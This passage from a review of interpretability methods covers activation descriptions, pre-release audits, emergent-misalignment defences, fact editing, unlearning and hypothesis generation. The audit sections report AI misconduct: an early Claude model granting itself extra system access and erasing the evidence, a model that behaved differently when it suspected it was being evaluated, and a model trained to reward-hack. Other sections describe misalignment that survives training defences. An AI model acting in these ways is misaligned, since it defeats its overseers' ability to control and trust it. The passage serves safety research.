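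The share of variation that the reconstruction explains is

1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation).

The reconstruction score is 0 if the second copy always returns the mean activation and 1 if it reconstructs the activation perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee an accurate description. The two copies could develop a code in which a false statement about a king means that the text concerns cooking. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that such codes consistently developed in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar method whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at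 classifying the same activations.

The descriptions also contain invented details. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text is about a historical dynasty and the description wrongly mentions a particular king. They found the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims didn't fall with training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the problem by briefly rewarding true claims and penalising false ones at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

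### Whether descriptions add anything to the text

Even a true description of activations may only repeat the text the model was reading. Li and colleagues found that a model given the text answered factual questions about as well as methods that read activations. To test for information that the text didn't contain, they trained a model on biographies of invented people, then tried to recover those people's attributes from its activations. Patchscopes and LIT scored 0% on every attribute, and LIT still scored 0% after the researchers trained its describing model on similar biographies. A linear probe averaged 25%, compared with 10% for chance, so the activations held at least some of the information that the descriptions failed to convey.

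Newer methods do better on some tests. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The NLAs' descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the NLAs had been trained only on the models from before they learned to hint. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that an NLA usually keeps working after the audited model is lightly fine-tuned, so auditors don't have to train a new one each time. In the secret-word test, an NLA can't copy the word from the text, but it may be able to guess it from the hints. The matching black-box baseline would give the hints to a language model and ask for the word.

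Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, using either the text or descriptions of its own activations. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate when it saw descriptions of four to eight activations than when it saw the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. A stronger model is therefore a better way to learn about the writer. The descriptions are more useful for finding out what Qwen has inferred, although the NLA that wrote them may have made the inference itself.

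More training didn't always make the NLAs more useful for auditing. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every score rose steeply over the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved maths problems, while the reconstructions kept improving. A description that repeats the text may help rebuild the activation without giving an auditor new information.

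The hardest test so far used behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising answers to realistic prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, when asked to explain a function that returns random numbers from 2 to 11, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

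An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then read each original exchange and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of the agent could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of these tools improved the predictions for either model tested. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 improved the prompts and settings overnight. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the detail to be edited and the behaviour. But among the edits that changed the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

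Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, because using these could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. An auditor with access to the model can make the edit and sample new replies, and a full investigation of one behaviour this way cost roughly $1–2. The test also gave the agent a hypothesis to judge, so it didn't measure whether descriptions help an auditor think of one.

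Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test that, on the reward-hacking model from the game by Marks and colleagues. Agents with an NLA found the root cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than the baselines. They could do so without the training data, which had been key for the earlier agents. This could help outside auditors who have a model's weights but not its training data. However, the result comes from only one model, with a trait that researchers put there.

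### Audits of models before release

Developers also use these methods on models they are about to release, where nobody knows the right answer. For example, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being evaluated, which increased misaligned behaviour in its tests. The same tests without steering, which served as the black-box baseline, would have suggested that there was nothing to find. A stronger black-box baseline would use tests rewritten to look more like ordinary use. Some of the increase could also come from disturbing the model, and steering with a random vector of the same length would help rule this out.

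Anthropic used NLAs to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't write so. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the method by changing its inputs, the descriptions mentioned being tested more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that these checks can't establish what the model believes. Activations that represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format would produce the same pattern.

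The same audit found a problem whose cause the researchers could verify. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne", which suggests that the mention of vodka wasn't the trigger. The descriptions led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. This is good evidence that descriptions can suggest where to look. Searching the training data for English prompts with foreign replies might also have found the fault, but the researchers don't report comparing the two methods.

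Bazzani and Mossing describe two later cases. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more access to a computer system than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. The actions were visible without an NLA, so the descriptions mainly added a possible motive. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions mentioned a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's output did. A reader of the transcript would have had less evidence in this case, but might still have guessed that a task was a graded exercise. Bazzani and Mossing don't mention comparing the NLA with such a reader in either case.

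During Anthropic's audit of the Claude 4 models, one of the company's agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel. Through conversation alone, it found behaviours that Anthropic described in the system card, the safety report it publishes with a model. They included the models' tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. In a separate test, the agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had trained into models, although a person had to read through the many transcripts it flagged.

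## Shaping, editing and removing what a model has learned

An audit may show that a model has learned something its developers never meant to teach. Interpretability findings could help developers prevent this during training, or correct it afterwards by editing a fact in the model or removing its knowledge of a whole subject. The main baselines that ignore internals are better training data, instructions added to the training prompts, and ordinary fine-tuning.

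### Data that fit the wrong rule

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses in biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could separate the professions perfectly by learning gender. On a balanced test set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, its predictions matched the person's gender 87% of the time and the profession only 62%.

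The remedy, SHIFT, starts by estimating how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's output. This is roughly the feature's activation multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with it. If a feature has an activation of 3 and the output rises by 0.2 for each unit, removing the feature would lower the output by about 0.6. The researchers used these estimates to pick out 67 influential features, read texts that activated each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biographies. The procedure did not require any biographies of male nurses or female professors.

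The table gives percentages on the balanced set. A classifier that ignored gender would match it about 50% of the time.

| Method | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
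| Removing 55 single units chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Choosing features by human judgement led to the same profession accuracy as choosing them with balanced labels, and to better accuracy in the worst group. The SAE also mattered, because the researchers could interpret almost none of the model's individual units. The result is therefore evidence that understanding a model's internals is more useful than access to them alone.

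The comparison leaves out several simple alternatives, though. The only competing method it includes that works without balanced labels is the concept bottleneck, a classifier whose only inputs are how closely each activation matches a list of named concepts. *Bias in Bios* (2019), which introduced the dataset, deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies before training. This takes only a few lines of code, but other words can still reveal a person's gender, so it might not be enough when gender predicts the label perfectly. A developer could also ask a capable language model whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse, which requires no training data. Training on balanced examples works as well as SHIFT, so SHIFT is most useful when they can't be obtained, for example if every X-ray of a sick patient comes from one hospital and every X-ray of a healthy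 patient comes from another.

SHIFT also depends on people recognising unwanted features. In *FIND* (2020), a similar earlier system, crowd workers viewed word clouds for the features of small text classifiers and voted on them, and the researchers disabled features according to the votes. On two datasets of abusive language, disabling these features increased gender bias. The bias mostly fell when one annotator disabled every feature that involved gender words, an average of 18 out of 30, including some that also detected abuse. Marks and colleagues had an easier task because they built their data around gender and knew what to look for.

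Two later projects changed how SHIFT selects features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used SAEs specialised for rare concepts and again reduced the classifier's reliance on gender. But it chose features by their effect on the balanced set, so it needed labels that SHIFT does not need. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still used human judgement, as SHIFT does, and reports needing fewer features and much less computing time.

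Researchers have also used SAE features during fine-tuning. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), blocking features related to artefacts improved a medical model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The choice of features mattered, but a control with random features would show whether blocking artefact features is better than blocking other unimportant features.

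The SAE added much less in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), which studied a model that matches images with text. Limiting how far activations changed during fine-tuning made the model more robust, whether or not the limit used an SAE. The SAE version scored 0.1 to 0.3 points higher on five measures than a version based on principal components, and 0.2 points lower on a sixth.

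### Learning a task without its side effects

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by expressing anti-human views. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Even harmless-looking data, such as answers that express unpopular tastes in art and music, can cause it. A developer may want the model to learn the task in the data without learning to misbehave elsewhere.

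*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks chosen directions while the model trains. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure. Researchers first fine-tune the model normally and compare its activations before and after. They break the differences down into principal components or SAE features. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate each one most strongly and selects those that represent the unwanted concept. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the original model again, replacing each activation h at certain layers with

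h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together represent the unwanted concept. With only one direction, this is the same subtraction that removes a refusal direction. The later layers receive nothing along the blocked directions, so changing the weights to write along them can't reduce the training error. The developer lifts the block after training. Casademunt and colleagues reported up to ten times less misalignment in models that still learned to write insecure code. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes finding the unwanted direction from the weight changes themselves, so that nobody has to label it.

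Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, proposed keeping a model from becoming malicious by adding a vector for malice to its activations throughout training and removing the vector afterwards. If the model would fit the training data best with activations 5 units further along this direction, ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to produce those 5 units. When the vector already supplies them, the weights don't have to change in this way, so once the vector is removed, the model is no more malicious than it was before training.

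*Inoculation prompting* applies the same idea in words. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training prompt and leaves it out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that this instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a similarly worded placebo instruction that didn't mention the flaws had no such effect. The method needs no extra data or access to activations, so customers can use it through a fine-tuning service.

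A separate study with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on a problem much like the one with the biographies. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. The test data had the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the misleading data. As with deleting gendered words, the developer has to know what the misleading cue is. Small changes in wording can also matter. In a test on flattery, an instruction that began "Behave as if" became much less effective when the researchers changed "Behave" to "Respond".

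*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared persona vectors with several other defenses. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful code or advice. One defense, a KL penalty, penalises the model when its predictions drift from the original model's. Another mixes in harmless examples equal to 5% of the data, chosen either at random or by a score. The researchers also left out refusals, which had made the fine-tuned models less coherent. The score is high when deliberately misaligned models predict an example much worse than the original model does. It uses the models' output probabilities and no activations.

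The table shows their results in percent, averaged over the four datasets. The last column shows harmful answers on the subject of the training data. These answers stand in for the task the developer wants the model to learn, so higher is better.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Narrow behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
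| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random harmless data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The persona vector and the selected data both removed nearly all of the general misalignment. The persona vector kept the answers more coherent but prevented much of the narrow learning. The figures come from single runs, so the small difference in misalignment between the two means little. Inoculation prompting did poorly here, though Kaczér and colleagues found it worked better in a model with 32 billion parameters.

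Persona vectors failed in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own scored answers. Ordinary training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%. Accuracy stayed at 66% with a weak persona vector and fell to 38% with a stronger one. With inoculation prompting or mixed-in data, it still reached at least 91%. The KL penalty almost completely prevented the 7B model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols, a harmless task on which ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38%.

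Methods that limit how much a model changes can look good in tests like these, because only the unwanted behaviour spreads beyond the training subject. Riché and colleagues therefore used data that taught both a wanted and an unwanted trait that carried over to new prompts. In one of their nine set-ups, the model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Among the existing methods, inoculation prompting and persona vectors gave the best trade-offs on average, ahead of CAFT and the KL penalty. The CAFT result needs some caution, because the researchers found the directions using a different fine-tuned model from the one the original method would use.

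Their own method did best on average, although the confidence intervals are wide. They fine-tune a small set of extra weights on the unwanted trait, attach them while the model learns the task, and then discard them. Random weights of the same size gave no protection.

In three of the set-ups, prompts could not reliably bring out the unwanted trait before training. One of these used text in a cipher that the model couldn't yet write, and aimed to teach it French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in all three set-ups, and CAFT was slightly better. Persona vectors worked in two of them, and the extra weights worked in all three. Changing activations can therefore help where prompts fail, but so can ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no findings about internals.

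A defence may also hide a trait instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculation prompting and mixed-in data can both leave misbehaviour that returns when a prompt resembles the training context. After inoculation prompting, Riché and colleagues saw traits return when a system prompt negated the training instruction or merely copied its sentence structure. Their extra weights left far fewer of these triggers.

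*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that developers use inoculation prompting in frontier models. It got better results on one GPT-4.1 dataset by mixing examples of a model describing itself into the training data, but this increased the amount of data by up to 50%.

### Editing facts

A developer may also want to correct a single fact without retraining the model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues use *causal tracing* to find where a model processes a fact. They run the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save all its activations. They run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" much less likely. Then they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved activation. If the probability of "Paris" is 90%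 in the clean run, 10% in the noisy run and 60% with one activation restored, restoring that activation recovers 50 percentage points.

The largest recoveries tended to come from the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues then replaced facts by changing weights in a middle layer, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing recovers the most by restoring activations. They compared the tracing results for each fact with the success of edits at different layers, and found that edits could work well in layers where tracing had recovered little. When the edit replaced one fact with another, the tracing results didn't help in choosing which layer to edit. In one variant of the task they were somewhat related to success,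 but even there the layer's position in the network was a far better predictor.

This is possible because tracing shows that a restored activation carries enough information to recover the answer, while an edit only has to outweigh that information, which it can do from another layer. For example, if the middle layers add 4 units in favour of "Paris", an edit to another layer that adds 6 units in favour of "Rome" changes the answer without editing the middle layers.

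The tracing pattern is a stable finding, but a developer choosing where to edit would do better to try several layers on a few test facts and use whichever works best. For a handful of corrections, putting the right facts in the prompt may be simpler still.

### Choosing where to fine-tune

Location can still matter if researchers choose it differently. In *LOFIT* (2024), Yin, Ye and Durrett fine-tuned models by changing the outputs of only 3% of their *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. They first trained scaling factors for every head and selected the heads with the largest factors. They then trained a vector to add to each selected head's output, using at most 500 examples per task.

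As a control, they trained the same kind of vectors on heads chosen in other ways. Averaged over three models and three tasks, accuracy was 73.4% with the heads their method chose, 71.9% with heads chosen by linear probes and 69.4% with random heads. Their method beat random heads by about 6 points on a test of truthfulness and 5 points on reasoning from changed facts, but by less than 1 point on working out family relationships. On the truthfulness test, heads chosen for a different task did about as well as random heads or worse, so the method was not just finding heads that help on every task.

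Training the vectors raised accuracy more than choosing the heads did. With probe-selected heads in Llama 2 7B, adding the difference between average activations on truthful and untruthful answers gave 33% accuracy on the truthfulness test. Training the vectors for the same heads gave 57%, and training them for random heads gave 47%.

LoFiT roughly matched LoRA, the main alternative, over seven tasks while training 20 to 200 times fewer parameters, so its advantage is a smaller change to the model. LoFiT is compatible with the result from Hase and colleagues because Yin and colleagues located the heads by a trial round of fine-tuning on the task itself, which made their measure of importance much closer to the change they wanted to make.

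### Removing knowledge

Developers who release a model's weights may want to remove some of its knowledge first, such as details of dangerous biology. An *unlearning* method should reduce the model to guessing on questions about the subject, which means scoring about 25% if each has four options. The model should still answer other questions, including those on neighbouring subjects, and a little retraining should not restore the knowledge.

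The usual way to remove knowledge from a model is to fine-tune it. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy instead changed SAE features in two small Gemma models. Setting biology features to zero was ineffective, so they set them to negative values. Changing a single feature this way could make the model fail some biology questions with little damage outside biology. Removing several topics required changing several features at once, which caused side effects as large as those of an established fine-tuning method, or larger.

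In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), Muhamed and colleagues intervened only when the active features indicated the forbidden subject, and reported better trade-offs than leading fine-tuning methods. As with conditional steering, the natural baseline is a text classifier, which would block questions on the subject. Either method could suit a developer who controls how the model runs, but both leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the safeguard.

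Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the knowledge may survive in them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others. Retraining couldn't have taught the models the other facts, so correct answers meant the information was still in the weights. For the unlearning methods they tested, retraining recovered 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining.

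Interpretability may help remove facts from a model more thoroughly. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the components that look up facts about a subject, which they identified from earlier work on how models recall facts. This made unlearning more robust to rephrased questions and to retraining, with fewer side effects, than fine-tuning components chosen mainly for their effect on the output, as in causal tracing. The facts were simple ones, such as which sport an athlete plays, so removing a whole subject could be harder.

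Filtering the original training data is a strong baseline that doesn't use model internals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text on dangerous biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the subject, more than ten times as many as models treated with existing methods after training. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Only whoever trains a model from scratch can filter its original data, so a developer who starts from a finished model has to rely on the less durable methods applied after training.

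## Finding patterns that nobody had named

People who analyse a set of texts, like people who carry out an audit, may not know what to look for. A news site, for example, may know which headlines got more clicks without knowing why. It could fine-tune a model to predict clicks, but an accurate prediction wouldn't give the editor a reason in words. The editor could train a probe for one possible reason, such as a mention of animals, but would have to think of that reason first and then label examples.

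### From texts to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for this problem. It starts with texts that have a known outcome, such as headlines and their clicks. An OpenAI model converts each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers train an SAE on the embeddings. The SAE needs only about a thousand features because it has to cover only one dataset, not all of language.

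The next step selects the features that predict the outcome. If zᵢⱼ is the activation of feature j on text i, and yᵢ is the outcome for that text, the method finds the coefficients βⱼ that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ zᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The second term, the lasso penalty, pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. The researchers adjust λ until the number of features left equals the number of hypotheses they want, usually 20. (For yes-or-no outcomes, they use logistic regression with the same penalty.)

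For each selected feature, GPT-4o then compares texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and writes three descriptions of the difference. One description was "mentions being surprised or shocked". The method keeps the description that best separates 100 strongly activating texts from 100 weakly activating ones.

In the final test, which doesn't use the SAE, GPT-4o-mini reads held-out texts and marks whether each description applies. A regression then tests whether these marks predict the outcome. With 20 hypotheses, the regression includes all of them, and each counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

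This test is necessary because a feature can predict the outcome even if its description doesn't. Take the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. Movva and colleagues prove that the difference for the description is within δ of the difference for the feature, where

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the described property and without the active feature).

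Suppose a feature is active on 5% of texts and has a difference of 0.30, and its description matches it with precision 0.85 and recall 0.90. Then δ is about 0.16, so the description must have a difference of at least 0.14. But 14 of the 15 significant hypotheses about headlines had differences of 0.16 or less. With effects that small, the bound guarantees little unless the description matches the feature almost perfectly.

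### How many hypotheses, and at what cost

Movva and colleagues used three real datasets. The first had pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to visitors at random for the same article. The second had restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and the third had speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07 with the speaker's party.

One rival method, the topic model BERTopic, groups the embeddings into clusters and has a language model name them. HypoGeniC gives a language model labelled examples, asks it for hypotheses, and then uses the wrongly predicted examples to propose new ones. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units.

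The table gives the number of significant hypotheses out of 20, followed by how well all 20 together predicted the outcome. The measure of prediction is AUC for headlines and speeches, and the share of variation in ratings explained for reviews.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost (speeches) | Time (speeches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 / 0.69 | 15 / 0.76 | 15 / 0.70 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
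| BERTopic | 1 / 0.62 | 12 / 0.65 | 10 / 0.64 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 / 0.66 | 11 / 0.58 | 8 / 0.65 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| HypoGeniC | 3 / 0.65 | 12 / 0.78 | 5 / 0.68 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

HypotheSAEs produced 45 significant hypotheses in total, while the other methods tested produced at most 24 each. It costs much less than the two methods that rely more heavily on language models, because those methods use a language model to label every training text, while an SAE computes all its features at once. Most of the remaining cost comes from comparing descriptions. A version that writes only one description per feature cost $0.15 and still did better than BERTopic.

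BERTopic probably did so badly on headlines because it groups texts by subject, and both headlines in a pair are about the same article. It came much closer to HypotheSAEs when the patterns to be found were subjects. In a test on congressional bills, where the researchers defined the outcome by five known topics, HypotheSAEs matched the topics with an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.65 for BERTopic and 0.25 for HypoGeniC.

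The comparison with HypoGeniC is slightly uneven because HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to write its hypotheses, while the other methods used GPT-4o. HypoGeniC and NLParam also trained on 20,000 speeches, compared with 114,000 for HypotheSAEs, although all the methods could use the full set of headlines. The comparison leaves out a simpler baseline, putting thousands of headlines into one prompt and asking a strong model what the successful ones have in common.

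The count also overstates how varied the hypotheses are. Six of the 15 about restaurant reviews are versions of the same complaint, that the staff or service was bad. HypoGeniC has a similar problem, since its hypothesis that a reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" almost restates the rating. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports that human raters found hypotheses from HypotheSAEs more helpful than those from the baselines.

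Movva and colleagues also compared the method on speeches with counts of 300 phrases that earlier research had linked to one party or the other. The phrases alone predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses, from a run that produced 100, raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 stayed significant after controlling for the phrases. The hypotheses are also easier to interpret. Democrats used the phrase "oil companies" more often, but a count can't show whether they were praising or attacking the companies. The corresponding hypothesis was that the speech criticises oil companies.

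A significant hypothesis can still mislead. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the strongest sign of a Republican speaker, probably because Republicans controlled both chambers and the majority party manages the schedule. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, a 2026 extension of HypotheSAEs, lets researchers account for such factors when selecting features. For example, they could compare the parties only within speeches on the same policy area.

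Upworthy randomised which headline each visitor saw, so differences in clicks can be attributed to the headlines. But nobody randomised individual properties such as surprise, so an editor who wanted to know whether surprise attracts readers would have to test headlines that differ in little else.

These patterns all concern readers, diners and politicians, and reveal almost nothing about the OpenAI model that produced the embeddings. Finding them required no access to the model's weights. HypotheSAEs is good evidence that a tool from interpretability research is useful in practice, but not that anyone has used a finding about a model's internals. Other researchers have applied the tool to new kinds of text. For example, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for cues that distinguish AI-written text from human writing and builds classifiers from them.

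### Comparing datasets and models

A user may have two sets of texts, with no outcome to predict, and want to know how they differ. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and use an existing SAE with about 61,500 labelled features. For each feature, they calculate the share of texts in each set that activate it. If a feature is active in 40% of one chatbot's replies and the highest share for any other chatbot is 15%, the difference is 25 percentage points. A language model turns the features with the largest differences into up to ten hypotheses, and another checks whether each hypothesis applies to each reply.

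In the baselines, a language model compares replies to the same prompt without using the SAE and proposes differences, which the researchers then summarise or cluster. On average, the SAE hypotheses had larger verified differences than the baseline ones, at a half to an eighth of the cost. The advantage was clearest when comparing one chatbot with nine others. The SAE features can be reused for each comparison, while the baselines have to process the replies again. In one comparison, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 points more often than the other models. In another test, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated increased structured thinking in its answers to coding problems by 19 points.

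The measure of success favours the SAE method because that method selects features by their difference in frequency. The language models tended to propose broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning. A developer might care more about a small increase in flawed reasoning than a large increase in clarifying questions.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for properties that unexpectedly occur together. They used normalised pointwise mutual information:

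NPMI = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −ln p(i, j)

Here p(i) and p(j) are the shares of texts with each property, and p(i, j) is the share with both. The score is 0 if the properties are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each property appears in 4 of 1,000 texts and 3 texts have both, the score is 0.90. The researchers keep only high-scoring pairs whose labels have different meanings, to avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

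The researchers tested this by hiding ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian and full of emojis, some discussed baseball rules in slang, and some gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE method recovered the planted correlations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the texts were shuffled. The task suits a method that counts every pair of features better than a model asked to name up to ten correlations. A stronger baseline would have a language model label the texts first and then count the pairs, although it would cost more. On real data, a person still has to look through a long list of pairs to find the interesting ones.

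These comparisons use the internals of the reader model to study the models that wrote the replies. Because the method doesn't need access to the internals of the models being studied, an auditor can use it on a proprietary chatbot. It describes what the chatbot does but not the computation that produces that behavior. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, similarly distinguishes using SAEs for topic modelling from using them to explain an existing model.

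A pattern in training data can lead to a discovery about the model trained on it. Jiang and colleagues searched the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an openly released model, and found that maths prompts in a particular format were associated with the phrase "I hope it is correct". Prompts in that format also trigger the phrase in the model's replies. A few prompts are enough to check such a link once somebody suspects it.

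### Does discovery suit SAEs better than action?

Peng and colleagues, two of whom also led the work on HypotheSAEs, argue that SAEs have an advantage in this kind of task. Neither a probe nor an instruction can produce a list of concepts that the user hasn't thought of. In detection and steering, by contrast, the user supplies the concept, and good methods already exist. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, so in principle a classifier gains nothing by using it instead. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train language models to follow instructions.

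They also argue that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. If a feature for rude staff misses half the reviews that mention rude staff, it will make a poor detector. But the hypothesis that rude staff lower ratings can still be correct, and once somebody has described the feature, a language model can test the hypothesis by checking every review for rude staff directly.

The evidence on known concepts mostly fits this argument. Dense probes usually beat SAE probes at detection, and prompts beat SAE features at steering. SHIFT is an exception, because SAE features helped remove a known concept, gender. Peng and colleagues allow for exceptions. In their paper's original title, as listed in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), they advised using SAEs "not to act on known concepts". In the later version, they drop those words and state that SAEs may also be useful for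 known concepts.

The argument fits the evidence on discovery less well. An auditor searching for a hidden behaviour doesn't know the concept in advance either, yet SAE features helped less than varied prompts in AuditBench and gave no benefit in Pando. One likely reason is that the auditors had less data. HypotheSAEs can rank its features against thousands of outcomes, whereas the Pando auditor had ten decisions and AuditBench's SAE tool listed features on 50 generic prompts. SAEs seem to work best when the concept is unknown, there are enough texts to separate useful features from irrelevant ones, and somebody can check the result without the SAE.

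It is also unclear how much of the benefit is specific to SAEs. Peng and colleagues report that selecting from the embeddings without training an SAE gave worse hypotheses. That supports the SAE step in HypotheSAEs, but other methods that produce precise features might also group texts well.

Their other main example of discovery is about a model's own computation. Anthropic researchers had a model write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active, and the second line ended in "rabbit". Interventions on these features supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme. This discovery doesn't meet Marks's requirement of a goal outside interpretability.

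### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used probes to look for concepts that people already knew, and found many of them in the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't know, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

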